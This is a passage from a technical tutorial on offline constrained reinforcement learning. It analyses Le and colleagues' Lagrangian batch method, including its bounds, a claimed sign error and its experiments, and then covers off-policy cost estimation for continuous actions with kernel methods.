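3. Add π_t to the mixture π̂. The estimates for the mixture are the averages of the members' estimates. Update the average price λ̂ as well.
4. Learn another policy, π̃, at the average price λ̂ and evaluate it in the same way. Compute the duality gap below, and return π̂ if the gap is at most a chosen tolerance ω.
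5. Otherwise, raise the price if π_t exceeded the limit and lower it if π_t stayed below.

The target in step 1 is the same as in fitted Q evaluation, except that it uses the best available next action instead of the one a given policy would take. Finding the best action by trying every one requires a finite set of actions, which the method assumes.

Step 2 is necessary because the update needs the safety cost alone, but the Q-function from step 1 predicts the sum of the reward and the weighted safety cost. A policy could have a high combined value because its safety cost is low or because its reward is high.

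The duality gap in step 4 is the difference between two numbers:

upper value = V̂_r(π̃) − λ̂ · (V̂_c(π̃) − κ)

lower value = V̂_r(π̂) − B · max(V̂_c(π̂) − κ, 0).

The upper value is what the best policy could achieve under the average multiplier. The lower value is what the mixture achieves under its worst multiplier, which is zero if the mixture meets the limit and the cap B if it does not. The cap keeps the multipliers finite, though Le and colleagues note that an exact solution would need an infinite cap. A small gap between the two values means that the algorithm has nearly solved the game, but this test cannot detect errors in the cost estimates because both values come from the same log.

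### The price update, with the right sign

With m limits, let z_i = V̂_{c,i}(π_t) − κ_i be the amount by which the new policy exceeds limit i. The correct update is

λ_i ← B · λ_i · exp(+η·z_i) / Σ_j λ_j · exp(+η·z_j).

The learning rate η controls the size of the change. The sum has m + 1 terms because an extra entry with z = 0 holds the unused part of the budget B. All entries start at B/(m + 1).

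In the preprint, Le and colleagues print exp(−η·z_i), which would reduce the penalty on safety violations whenever a policy breaks the limit. The same minus sign appears in the conference version and in Le's 2020 thesis, *New Frameworks for Structured Policy Learning*. A variant in the preprint's appendix that uses ordinary gradient descent has the same error. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* uses a plus sign, as must any rule in which the multiplier player tries to penalise violations. The proofs are unaffected because they depend on the multiplier player penalising violations, not on the printed formula. The experiments probably used the right sign too, since in one of them early policies broke a limit and later ones met it.

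The robot shows how the corrected update works. Take B = 200 and η = 10, and assume that all estimates are exact.

| Round | Price λ | Policy learned | Cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | Always fast | +0.015 |
| 2 | 107.5 | Always medium | −0.004 |
| 3 | 105.5 | Always medium | −0.004 |
| 4 | 103.5 | Always fast | +0.015 |
| 5 | 111.0 | Always medium | −0.004 |

The Lagrange multiplier keeps moving around 105.3, and the policy keeps switching. After 1,000 rounds, 211 of the policies are "always fast", so the mixture is almost exactly the optimal one. Its expected cost is 0.00501, a little over the limit. Such small violations are normal for this kind of algorithm. If the update used the printed minus sign, the multiplier would fall every round and every policy would be "always fast".

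### How many rounds it takes

Let C̄ again be the largest total safety cost of an episode. Le and colleagues, who write Ḡ for this quantity, prove that after T rounds the duality gap is at most

2B·log(m + 1)/(ηT) + 2ηB·C̄².

The first term shrinks with more rounds, and the second shrinks with smaller steps. Setting η = ω/(4C̄²B) makes the second term ω/2, and the gap is then below ω after

T = 16·B²·C̄²·log(m + 1)/ω² rounds.

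For B = 10, C̄ = 1, one limit and ω = 0.1, the formula gives about 111,000 rounds. Each round needs two runs of fitted Q iteration and four of fitted Q evaluation, so the total is about 665,000 runs, each with K regressions. That would be impractical with neural networks. However, the formula gives a worst case, and the algorithm stops as soon as the measured gap is small enough.

The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of limits, and adding a second limit multiplies it by only about 1.6. The number of combinations in a search over fixed penalty weights grows much faster. With ten candidate weights per limit, there are ten combinations for one limit, 100 for two and 100,000 for five.

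The proof assumes that every learned policy is a true best response according to the estimates. Fitted Q iteration with a neural network may not find one, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that the gap closes.

### The guarantee for the final policy

The convergence result concerns estimated values, so Le and colleagues combine it with error bounds for the two fitted Q methods to get a result about true reward and cost. They assume that the coverage coefficient β_μ is finite and that the function class is closed under the Bellman updates of both methods.

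Let R̄ be the largest total reward and V̄ = R̄ + B·C̄ the largest priced value. Let π* be the best policy within the limit. Then with high probability

V_r(π̂) ≥ V_r(π*) − ω − (4 + B)·γ/(1 − γ)³ · ( √β_μ·ε + 2γ^{K/2}·V̄ )

V_c(π̂) ≤ κ + 2(R̄ + ω)/B + γ^{1/2}/(1 − γ)^{3/2} · ( √β_μ·ε + 2γ^{K/2}·V̄/(1 − γ)^{1/2} ).

As before, ε is the sample error and K is the number of regressions. The reward can thus fall short by the tolerance ω plus the learning and evaluation errors. The safety cost can exceed its limit by the evaluation errors plus 2(R̄ + ω)/B.

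That last term is different in the published theorem, which has 2(V̄ + ω)/B. Since V̄ itself contains B·C̄, the published term is always more than 2C̄, however large B is. No policy can have a cost above C̄, so the constraint half of the theorem as printed is true of every policy and rules nothing out. The proof in the appendix is better than the theorem. One of its lemmas establishes the smaller term with R̄, which goes to zero as B grows, and the final step replaces R̄ by V̄ without needing to. Le and colleagues say that a large B makes the violation small, so the smaller term is evidently what they meant. (They write C̄ for the quantity called R̄ here, which makes the slip easy to overlook.)

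The smaller term comes from bounding the penalty for exceeding the limit. If the mixture exceeds the limit by v, the multiplier player could impose a penalty of B·v. When the algorithm stops, the average multiplier imposes a penalty within ω of that amount. Under this multiplier, the mixture must also do nearly as well as a policy that obeys the limit, so its extra reward must nearly offset the penalty. The proof allows at most 2R̄ of extra reward, so B·v is at most 2R̄ + 2ω.

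A higher cap therefore gives a tighter guarantee on cost but needs more rounds and more data. The table uses R̄ = C̄ = 1, one limit and ω = 0.1. The last column follows from the theorem's requirement that the number of records grow in proportion to V̄⁴/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Cap B | Possible excess over the limit, before estimation error | Rounds in the worst case | Records needed for the same ε, relative to B = 10 |
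|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 111,000 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.073 | 1.0 million | 63 |
| 220 | 0.01 | 54 million | 163,000 |

An excess of 0.01 is still twice the robot's limit of 0.005. Running the algorithm with a stricter limit can make up for the excess, provided that some policy can meet the stricter limit. With B = 30 and a real limit of 0.1, the stricter limit would be about 0.027.

The estimation terms are worse, with a factor of about 14 million in front of the reward error when γ = 0.99 and B = 10. The bound for fitted Q iteration alone has a factor of about 2 million, compared with 995 for fitted Q evaluation, so in this theory learning a policy is much harder than evaluating one. Like the bound for fitted Q evaluation, the overall bound is far too loose to certify a policy.

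The probability in the theorem also needs a small correction. The proof bounds the chance of a bad estimate in each round separately, but the cost of the mixture is an average over all rounds, so the estimates must be good in every round. Dividing the permitted failure probability among T rounds adds a log T term to the required number of records. For 111,000 rounds that term is about 12, a modest increase. Moreover, the bound for fitted Q evaluation is stated for a given policy, whereas the loop evaluates policies it learned from the same log.

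### Meeting the limit on average

The guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole. Suppose half of its policies have an expected cost of 0 and the other half 0.01. The mixture satisfies a limit of 0.005, but in half of all episodes the agent follows a policy whose expected cost is twice the limit. Whether this matters depends on how often a policy is drawn. If every robot in a fleet draws a new policy for each journey, all robots carry the same average risk, but if each robot draws once and keeps its policy, about half the fleet is permanently over the limit.

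Users may also want a single policy that behaves the same way each time. Le and colleagues suggest picking the best one from the mixture, using the fitted Q evaluation estimates the algorithm has already computed. They don't define "best", but a natural reading is the policy with the highest estimated reward among those with an estimated cost under the limit. For the robot, that policy is "always medium", and the reward drops from 2.42 to 2.

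The theorem applies to the average over the mixture, so it doesn't cover the choice of a single policy, which can be worse than that average. With many policies to choose from, some cost estimates will also be too low by chance, and the selection favours those policies.

The gradient-descent variant in the appendix also returns a single policy, but it does so by representing each Q-function as a list of weights, averaging the weights over the rounds, and taking the best action according to the result. It still estimates the policy's cost by averaging the earlier policies' costs. That is correct for a mixture but generally wrong for a policy built from averaged weights, which may choose actions that few of the earlier policies would have chosen.

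### The frozen lake experiment

Le and colleagues tested the full method on the frozen lake with the same 5,000 logged episodes. The cost limit of 0.1 was about 75% of the logging policy's cost. They set B to 30 and η to 50.

The duality gap fell quickly and steadily towards zero. When run on the lake, the mixture of learned policies met the safety limit in every round. Its success rate at reaching the goal rose to that of a deep Q-network, a policy that had learned by trial and error on the lake without any safety limit. The mixture was safer than the logging policy and reached the goal more often.

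Convergence was much faster than the theory predicts. With η = 50, B = 30 and C̄ = 1, the second term of the convergence bound is 3,000, while rewards in this problem lie between 0 and 1. The bound is too loose to be useful at that step size, so the convergence is an empirical finding.

The lake is also an easy case for a constrained method, because reaching the goal and avoiding holes hardly conflict. A fall ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal, so even a policy optimized only for reaching the goal benefits from avoiding holes. The mixture matched the unconstrained policy's success while meeting the limit, which suggests that the limit reduced its success little or not at all. A harder test would include a shortcut past the holes that saved time but raised the risk of falling.

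It is unclear how good the coverage was, because the paper describes the logging policy in two conflicting ways. In the main text, the policy follows the shortest path to the goal with some random actions added. In the appendix, it acts at random 95% of the time and follows a trained network the other 5%. The second policy would visit far more of the grid and make every candidate policy easier to evaluate.

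### The car-racing experiment

In the racing game, speed conflicts with the limits because a driver can get round the track faster by cutting corners and braking often. Le and colleagues required the new policy to keep both costs, braking and distance from the centre of the lane, at or below 75% of the totals for a driver trained online with a variant of the deep Q-network.

The game's controls are continuous, but the experiment used only 12 combinations of steering (left, straight or right), gas (on or off) and brake (0.2 or 0). The agent saw three recent images at a time and held each action for three frames. The track has 281 tiles, and the agent earned about 3.6 points for each new tile and lost 0.1 points per time step.

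The log came from randomised driving by the online-trained driver. Le and colleagues report about 1,500 episodes in the preprint and about 5,000 in the conference version, with the same number of transitions in both. The average episode would be about 63 transitions long by the first count and about 19 by the second.

The mixture exceeded the braking limit for the first several rounds. After that it met both limits, and its driving score was comparable to that of the policy trained online without limits. It also did much better than the logging policy on the score and both costs. Most of the individual policies in the mixture also met the limits, so choosing a single one would have been less risky in this case.

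Le and colleagues compared their algorithm with regularised learning, which adds the costs to the objective with fixed weights and learns a policy once. They used the weights that their own algorithm had found. To learn the policy, they used least-squares policy iteration, a batch method whose Q-function is linear in a set of features, and took the features from a neural network that had performed well. The resulting policy scored well on driving but did not keep the costs acceptably low.

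This comparison changes two things, because the baseline had fixed penalty weights and a different learner. Le and colleagues separated the two better by searching a grid of fixed weights with both learners. About 10% of the resulting policies met both limits, and none of those came from least-squares policy iteration. So fixed weights did sometimes work with fitted Q iteration, and the baseline's learner caused part of its failure. The results changed a lot between neighbouring weights, as they do for the robot around 105.3. Someone with only a log would still need off-policy evaluation to tell which 10% of the policies to trust.

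### Why frequent costs made the task easier

Safety costs were common in the data from both experiments, with more than 600 falls in the lake log alone. When a new policy exceeded a limit, the method therefore had plenty of data to detect this and could raise the penalty on that cost.

When costs are rare, the loop can fail without warning. The robot's log contains about 100 fast journeys, each with a 2% chance of a crash, so the chance that none of them ended in a crash is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. In that case, fast driving has the highest reward and an estimated cost of zero. The Lagrange multiplier on the cost falls each round, every new policy always drives fast, and the duality gap closes. The algorithm returns a policy with an estimated cost of 0 and a true cost of 0.02, far over the limit.

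## Why was the first method limited to discrete actions?

The 2019 method of Le and colleagues picks each action from a finite list, such as the four compass moves on the frozen lake. Many machines have continuous controls, such as a steering angle or a motor torque that can take any value in a range. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who propose a rival offline method in *SaFormer*, write that Le and colleagues' use of off-policy evaluation for the safety constraints "limits their approach to the discrete action space".

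Fitted Q iteration, the step that learns the new policy, needs a finite list of actions. Fitted Q evaluation works just as well with continuous actions, so it does not explain the limit.

### Where the algorithm uses the finite list

Le and colleagues assume a finite action set when they state the formal problem. The table shows which steps in one round of their algorithm rely on this assumption.

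| Step | What it does with actions | Needs a finite set? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q iteration: regression targets | Finds the best action in the next state of every record | Yes |
| Fitted Q iteration: final policy | Finds the best action in each state the agent meets | Yes |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Looks up the action that the candidate policy takes in each next state | No |
| Averaging the policies and estimates | Nothing | No |
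| Duality gap | Learns and evaluates one more policy | Only for the learning |
| Price update | Nothing | No |

The regression target in fitted Q iteration requires the maximum of Q(s′, a) over all actions, while the target in fitted Q evaluation requires only Q(s′, π(s′)). Suppose a candidate policy sets the throttle to 0.37 in the next state. The evaluation target then requires the current Q-function's value only at 0.37, which a regression that takes the throttle as a numerical input can estimate even if the log only has records at 0.35 and 0.40. A neural network with a separate output for each of 12 actions would need a new design for continuous actions, but the algorithm's steps would stay the same.

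Fitted Q iteration defines its policy only as the action with the highest Q-value, so evaluating that policy with continuous actions would require a search to find π(s′) for every record. A policy network that outputs the action directly, such as a throttle setting, doesn't need this search.

Later work confirms that this kind of evaluation is possible. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) describe a cost critic, which is a learned Q-function for the safety cost. Its update has the same form as in fitted Q evaluation. Their own method for continuous control builds on a modified version of this critic. Zhang and colleagues praise that method's results in continuous spaces in the same paragraph where they criticize Le and colleagues.

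Their explanation would be much more plausible if the 2019 method had relied on importance sampling, but Le and colleagues used it only as a comparison, not in the learning loop. Importance sampling weights depend on the logged actions matching the candidate policy's, and with a deterministic policy and continuous actions an exact match essentially never happens. Le and colleagues had a version of this problem even with only 12 actions. In the racing game, where episodes lasted up to 469 steps, per-decision importance sampling typically estimated the cost of their deterministic policy as 0. The estimator still made large errors when they replaced the policy with a slightly randomised approximation.

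The error bounds, however, need a finite action set for evaluation as well as learning. Both bounds contain the coverage coefficient β_μ, which compares the data with every possible sequence of policies. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) proves that such coefficients are infinite for continuous actions if the logging policy spreads its choices smoothly over a range. The log then has zero probability of containing exactly the action that a deterministic policy would take. Fitted Q evaluation still produces an estimate, but the 2019 theorem no longer limits its error.

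The outer loop can use any batch learner, and Le and colleagues mention DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, as an example of an online method that repeatedly solves batch problems. The least-squares policy iteration in their appendix also picks the best action from a list. The restriction to discrete actions therefore comes from the policy learners they chose.

### Why the best action is hard to find

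Finding the best action is easy when there are only a few to try. The racing log has about 94,000 transitions, so trying all 12 actions in every next state takes about 1.1 million evaluations of the Q-function per regression. With continuous actions, each transition needs its own search over a range of values, repeated in every round of regression. *Greedy Actor-Critic* (2018) describes this search as a potentially difficult optimisation problem, which also slows down the agent when it has to act quickly.

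The search is difficult because a neural network's Q-function can have many peaks. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by swerving left or right, but crashes if it goes straight. The Q-function then has one peak on each side and a valley between them. A search that moves uphill from a slight left turn reaches the left peak, even if the right one is higher. The problem is non-convex, and in general no efficient method can guarantee the best solution.

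One way to avoid the problem is to restrict the Q-function to a form whose best action is easy to calculate, such as a quadratic function of the action, which can have a single peak with a simple formula. But a single peak cannot represent both ways around the obstacle, and *Greedy Actor-Critic* reports that restricted forms can be problematic in some environments.

Another option is to draw a few candidate actions from the current policy and use the best of them. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) takes such a target from an earlier paper. With one candidate, the target is on average that of fitted Q evaluation. As the number of candidates grows, it approaches the maximum over all actions, provided the policy could choose any action. Sampling makes the search manageable but may miss the best action.

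A perfect search would create another problem, because the action with the highest estimated value is often overestimated. Suppose 12 actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 1.6 on average, and with 1,000 actions, by 3.2. In practice, the errors of similar actions are usually related, so the overestimate grows more slowly with the number of actions.

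Fakoor and colleagues explain why this overestimation is worse in batch learning. Estimates are least reliable for actions missing from the log, so those actions are especially likely to have the highest estimated values. The inflated values then enter the regression targets and raise the estimates for actions in the log. Since the same function predicts both, the estimates for missing actions can rise further, and the cycle repeats. A batch learner can't discover the mistake by trying the overrated action, as an online learner would.

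In constrained learning, the policy maximises r − λc, so it tends to choose actions with underestimated safety costs as well as overestimated rewards. Fitted Q evaluation doesn't maximise over actions, but it estimates the cost of the chosen action from the same log, so it is not a fully independent check. If the log has no records of that action, the regressions used for learning and evaluation both extrapolate and can have the same error.

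### Searching for a policy instead of an action

Antos, Munos and Szepesvári had already published a version of fitted Q iteration for continuous actions in 2007. Instead of finding the best action separately for each record, their method searches a restricted class of policies for the one with the highest average Q-value. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) uses a similar approach for problems in which each action is itself a function. Each round has three steps:

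1. Compute the targets y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), using the policy π from the previous round.
2. Fit a new Q-function to these targets.
3. Search the policy class for the policy with the highest average Q(s′, π(s′)) over the logged next states, minus a penalty for complexity.

The first step is the same as in fitted Q evaluation. Each round needs one search instead of 94,000, although that search can still be non-convex. A restricted policy is also less able to exploit an error that affects only a few records.

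The disadvantage is that one policy has to work in every state. Suppose the delivery robot should drive at 12 km/h on dry roads and 4 km/h on ice. If the policy class allows only one speed for all roads, the robot will drive at the wrong speed on at least one surface, however good the Q-function is. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* separates the loss caused by this restriction from the error of learning within the class. More data reduce only the learning error.

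Le and colleagues mention the 2007 method in a footnote, calling it a variant of fitted policy iteration and "not the version of FQI under consideration". The footnote supports their claim that nobody had published a complete analysis of fitted Q iteration with general nonlinear functions. They give no reason there why the older method could not be used in their loop. With the older method, the convergence argument would still work if the search found the best policy in the class each time. The result would then be close to the best mixture of policies from that class, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

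The known guarantee for the 2007 method is weak, though. According to Haußmann and colleagues, its error bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(4(d+1))), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the length of the log and d is the number of action dimensions. Halving the bound therefore takes 256 times as much data with one action dimension and about 4.3 billion times as much with seven.

### The price of a grid

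The simplest way to use the 2019 method with continuous controls is to allow only a few settings of each. According to *Online Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Exploration* (2016), the researchers who introduced fitted Q iteration in 2005 also always discretised the actions, because finding the maximum otherwise took too much computation.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of controls, a problem that *Value Iteration in Continuous Actions, States and Time* (2021) also points out. A robot arm with seven joints and five settings per joint has 5⁷ = 78,125 possible actions. A log as long as the racing log would average 1.2 records per action across all states. Trying every action for every record would take about 7.3 billion evaluations per regression.

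The large number of actions also weakens the error bound, which contains the square root of β_μ. The ceiling of L·M on β_μ requires the logging policy to take every action with a probability above 1/M. The probabilities in a state add up to 1, so M has to be larger than the number of actions:

| Action set | Number of actions | √M is above |
|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 12 | 3.5 |
| Seven joints, three settings each | 2,187 | 46 |
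| Seven joints, five settings each | 78,125 | 279 |
| Seven joints, ten settings each | 10,000,000 | 3,162 |

Going from 12 actions to 78,125 multiplies √M by about 81. To keep this part of the bound the same, the sample error ε must be about 81 times smaller, which requires about 6,500 times as many records.

Better logging can't prevent this, because β_μ is always at least the number of actions. It is a maximum over all policies, including one that always chooses the action the logging policy chooses least often. With 78,125 actions, that action has a probability of at most 1/78,125, so the ratio is at least 78,125 in some state the policy reaches. Even uniform logging only achieves this minimum. For a single candidate policy, the coverage coefficient C^π can be much lower, since it depends only on actions the candidate takes.

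A coarse grid also loses precision near a safety limit. Suppose a robot can drive at any speed v from 0 to 1, its reward is v, and its probability of crashing on a journey is 0.02·v⁴. If the limit on that probability is 0.005, the best constant speed is about 0.71. On a grid with steps of 0.25, the nearest speeds are 0.75 and 0.5. A speed of 0.75 has a crash probability of 0.0063, which exceeds the limit. A speed of 0.5 has a crash probability of 0.00125, a quarter of the limit, but earns 29% less reward than the best speed.

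Mixing policies recovers most of the loss. Driving at 0.75 on about 74% of journeys and at 0.5 on the rest gives a mean speed of 0.68 and meets the limit, though only on average, as with any mixture.

The performance lost by using a grid of actions depends on the task. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Exploration* describes earlier tests of Binary Action Search, a method that avoids the maximisation. It strongly outperformed methods with a finite number of actions on two control problems that penalised the square of the action, where moderate and precise actions worked better. Its results were unsatisfying on a third problem, in which a car has to get up a hill. The best strategy there uses only the extreme actions, so a grid containing just those would lose nothing.

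Methods for continuous actions can also need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions, d. Haußmann and colleagues study how fast the learned policy's loss can shrink as the log size, N, grows. With a finite action set, their bound for fitted Q iteration falls in proportion to N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. If actions are continuous and the only assumption is that the regression errors change at a limited rate with the action, the bound falls in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)). For seven joints, halving it takes 2⁹ = 512 times as much data. They also prove that no learner can improve on this exponent in general, even one that chooses its own experiments.

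A well-chosen grid would achieve about the same rate. With k settings per control, the estimation error is roughly proportional to √(kᵈ/N) and the loss of precision to 1/k. Setting k to N^(1/(d+2)) makes both proportional to N^(−1/(d+2)). A fundamentally better rate requires more knowledge about the problem. For example, Haußmann and colleagues show that the rate returns to N^(−1/2) for some classes of functions that are linear in known features, where a large error at one action must also appear at many others.

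### The objection about exploration

Xu and colleagues instead criticise the 2019 method for assuming that the logging policy explores sufficiently. They argue that this assumption is usually false in practice, especially in continuous control tasks with many dimensions. The method does make this assumption, since its guarantee requires a finite β_μ, and Le and colleagues describe the condition with M as requiring a "sufficiently exploratory" logging policy.

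Many real logs fail this condition even when there are few possible actions. A factory controller that always takes the same action in a given state gives every other action a probability of zero, so no finite M is large enough. The experiments of Le and colleagues did not test this case, because both logs came from deliberately randomised behaviour.

The restriction to discrete actions is the more immediate obstacle for someone with a seven-jointed robot arm, because the published algorithm cannot run without dividing the arm's continuous actions into a grid. Replacing fitted Q iteration with a method that trains an explicit policy for continuous actions removes this restriction. The cost evaluation and the Lagrange multiplier updates can stay the same.

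Poor exploration is the more serious problem because it affects both learning and evaluation, and changing the policy learner does not add the missing records. The combination lock has only two actions, yet evaluating a policy on it can take an exponential number of episodes. In a continuous-control example from Fakoor and colleagues, a standard method with an explicit policy could choose actions easily, but when it learned from a fixed log, its value estimates grew far too high and the resulting policy performed badly.

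## How can cost be estimated when actions are continuous?

A policy with continuous controls can output a speed or a steering angle directly, but its safety cost must still be estimated from logged data. Fitted Q evaluation handles such policies without any change, but it must extrapolate to actions missing from the log. Importance sampling fails if the policy picks one exact action in each state. Researchers have worked around this by counting records with nearby actions, which causes errors wherever the cost changes suddenly with the action.

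### Why no record matches

Suppose the delivery robot can drive at any speed from 0 to 1, and the logging policy drew each journey's speed uniformly from that range. The candidate policy always drives at 0.93. The logging policy had zero probability of picking exactly 0.93, or any other exact speed. No record matches, so every importance weight is 0, and the estimated cost is also 0.

A stochastic candidate doesn't have this problem. If it draws its speed uniformly between 0.88 and 0.98, its probability density in that range is 10, while the logging density is 1. Every logged journey in the range then has a weight of 10, all others have a weight of 0, and the estimate is unbiased. Kallus and Uehara (2020) explain in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* that a deterministic policy puts all its probability on a single point, so it has no density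 to divide by the logging density.

Deterministic policies matter because the policy with the highest reward is generally deterministic. Under a cost limit, the best policy may be a mixture of policies, but those policies can be deterministic, and each needs its own cost estimate.

### Counting nearby actions

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*, give credit to records with similar actions. Their method is for problems with one decision per episode, such as choosing a drug dose or the robot's speed for a journey. A kernel k, which is a symmetric function with a total area of 1, sets the credit, and the bandwidth h sets how close an action must be to count. The estimate is

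V̂_c(π) = (1/n) · Σ k((a_i − π(s_i))/h) / (h · π_b(a_i | s_i)) · c_i.

The simplest kernel is flat, with k(u) = 1/2 for u between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. It gives the same credit to all actions within h of the policy's action. Other kernels reduce the credit gradually with distance.

Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of action a in state s. The average contribution of a record in state s is

∫ π_b(a | s) · k((a − π(s))/h) / (h · π_b(a | s)) · Q(s, a) da = ∫ k(u) · Q(s, π(s) + hu) du.

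The logging density cancels, and what remains is the average cost of actions around π(s). If Q is smooth in the action, it is approximately Q + hu·Q′ + ½h²u²·Q″ near π(s). The middle term averages to zero because the kernel is symmetric, so

bias ≈ ½h² · ∫u²k(u)du · E[ Q″(s, π(s)) ]

variance ≈ 1/(nh) · ∫k(u)²du · E[ E[c² | s, π(s)] / π_b(π(s) | s) ].

A larger bandwidth lowers the variance but raises the bias. The best bandwidth shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), and the mean squared error then falls in proportion to n^(−4/5). Halving the typical error therefore takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with four times for a stochastic policy.

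When the cost is smooth, the bias can be tiny. For example, if the crash probability is 0.02·v⁴ at speed v, a policy at speed 0.9 has a true cost of 0.0131. A flat kernel with h = 0.05 adds a bias of 0.00008, far less than the standard error of about 0.004 with 10,000 journeys.

In a synthetic test with 10 to 300 records, Kallus and Zhou's kernel estimates converged to the true value, while a method that sorted the actions into ten bins stayed biased. The kernel method had somewhat of an advantage because its bandwidth shrank as the log grew, while the number of bins stayed at ten. The theory requires the average outcome to be twice differentiable at the policy's action, but in this test it was not, so the method can tolerate some roughness.

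They also used the estimator to learn doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from records of real patients with simulated doses. The loss was the distance between the chosen dose and a band of 10% around the patient's known correct dose. This loss suits a kernel because it rises gradually as the dose moves away from the band. A linear dosing rule learned with the kernel had an average loss of 10.2, compared with 11.0 for a rule learned from a regression model and 11.7 for giving everyone the mean dose. The best linear rule, fitted with knowledge of the correct doses, had a loss of 8.9.

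The formula also needs the logging density, which the analyst often has to estimate. According to *Balancing Covariates for Continuous Treatments by Exploiting Continuity* (2026), poor density estimates lead to unstable weights and substantial bias. To address this, the paper proposes weights that balance the recorded features.

 

A kernel can also reduce the effect of errors in the assumed logging policy. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) reports that a kernel-based version of self-normalised weighting outperformed the ordinary version in most settings where the assumed logging policy was slightly wrong. The kernel-based version became much less accurate when rewards were continuous, and the paper did not test deterministic candidate policies.

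### What happens at a threshold

Now suppose the robot can tip over in a particular bend, so that the crash probability is 0.05 at speeds above 0.92 and zero below. The log again holds 10,000 journeys with uniformly distributed speeds, and the analyst uses a flat kernel with h = 0.05.

| Policy's speed | Speeds that count | Share of them above 0.92 | Expected estimate | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
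| 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 30% | 0.015 | 0 |
| 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 60% | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The kernel overestimates the safe policy's cost and underestimates the risky policy's. The standard error at 0.93 is about 0.0055, so a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 0.019 to 0.041 and excludes the true cost. With the same bandwidth, a log ten times as long would give a narrower interval around the same wrong value.

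The bias formula is unreliable here because it assumes a smooth cost. The true cost curve is flat at both 0.90 and 0.93, so the curvature Q″ is zero at those points and the formula predicts no bias. Kallus and Zhou suggest choosing the bandwidth by estimating the quantities in their formulas, including this curvature. If the curvature were correctly estimated as zero, the chosen window would be infinitely wide.

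Constrained learning makes the problem worse because faster driving earns more reward, which moves the learner towards the threshold. With a cost limit of 0.03, the fastest speed below 0.95 whose estimated cost is within the limit is 0.93, but its true cost is 0.05. With a limit of 0.01, the learner would stop at 0.89 and give up some speed for no gain in safety.

Reducing h to 0.01 removes the bias at 0.93, because every speed in the window is then above the threshold. But only about 200 journeys remain, so the standard error rises to 0.016. The analyst also doesn't know in advance how narrow the window has to be.

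Another solution is to deploy a policy that draws its speed uniformly between 0.88 and 0.98, for which the estimate of 0.03 is unbiased. The robot would then behave less consistently, which may be unacceptable. Lee, Guntara and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*, point out that industrial robots need precise control without random variation.

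A method that looks for jumps suits this problem better. *Deep Jump Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Continuous Treatment Settings* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2020) divides the range of actions into intervals, using change-point detection to find the boundaries from the data. If the method found the boundary at 0.92, it could pool the roughly 800 journeys above it. The estimate for speed 0.93 would then be 0.05 on average, with a standard error of about 0.008. Finding the boundary is feasible here because the log contains about 40 crashes, all above 0.92, but it would be much harder with only two or three.

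Shi, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons*, outline a possible extension to problems with many steps. It runs fitted Q iteration with a Q-function that is constant within each action interval, and it penalises the number of intervals. They do not test it.

The reward and the safety cost may also need different bandwidths, since a robot's reward can rise smoothly with speed while its crash risk jumps. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments* (2025) tunes the kernel and bandwidth separately for each auction outcome.

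### At the edge of the log

A kernel estimate can also be too low when part of the window lies outside the range of possible actions. At the robot's top speed of 1, half of the window lies above any possible speed and contains no records. The expected estimate is therefore 0.025, half the true cost of 0.05, so driving at top speed would wrongly appear to meet a limit of 0.03. Kallus and Zhou correct for this by dividing the estimate by the share of the kernel that lies within the possible range.

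This correction doesn't help when actions are possible but absent from the log. If the logged speeds stop at 0.9, the log contains no crashes, so the estimated cost of driving at 0.93 is zero. A policy further from the data gets an estimate of zero whatever costs were logged, because none of its weights are positive. Kallus and Zhou note that a learner minimising a loss can exploit this by choosing actions far from any recorded ones. They suggest penalising estimates with high variance, and in the warfarin study they restricted the dosing rules to overlap with the data.

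The average weight is a useful check on coverage because it is about 1 when coverage is good. In the log that stops at 0.9, the weights for the policy at 0.93 average 0.2, which means that 80% of the window contains no logged actions.

Conditions may also change between logging and deployment, for example if the log covers roads only in summer. Leung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data*, extend the kernel estimator to handle such shifts and prove that their estimates converge, with finite-sample bounds.

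### Several controls at once

With more controls, a record counts only if its action is close to the policy's action in every dimension, so the variance is proportional to 1/(nhᵈ) for d action dimensions. The table assumes uniform logging over each control's range and the same half-width of 0.05. Its last column assumes the analyst always uses the best bandwidth.

| Action dimensions | Expected records in the window, out of 10,000 | Data needed to halve the typical error |
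|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.7 times as much |
| 2 | 100 | 8 times |
| 3 | 10 | 11 times |
| 7 | 0.001 | 45 times |

With three dimensions and a crash probability of 0.05 throughout the window, the window has a 61% chance of containing no crash, which would make the estimate zero. Keeping 1,000 records would require a window covering 46% of each control's range, which could hide almost any threshold.

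The number of state features doesn't affect these rates. Kallus and Zhou present this as an advantage over kernel regression on states and actions together, which gets much worse as features are added.

### Long episodes

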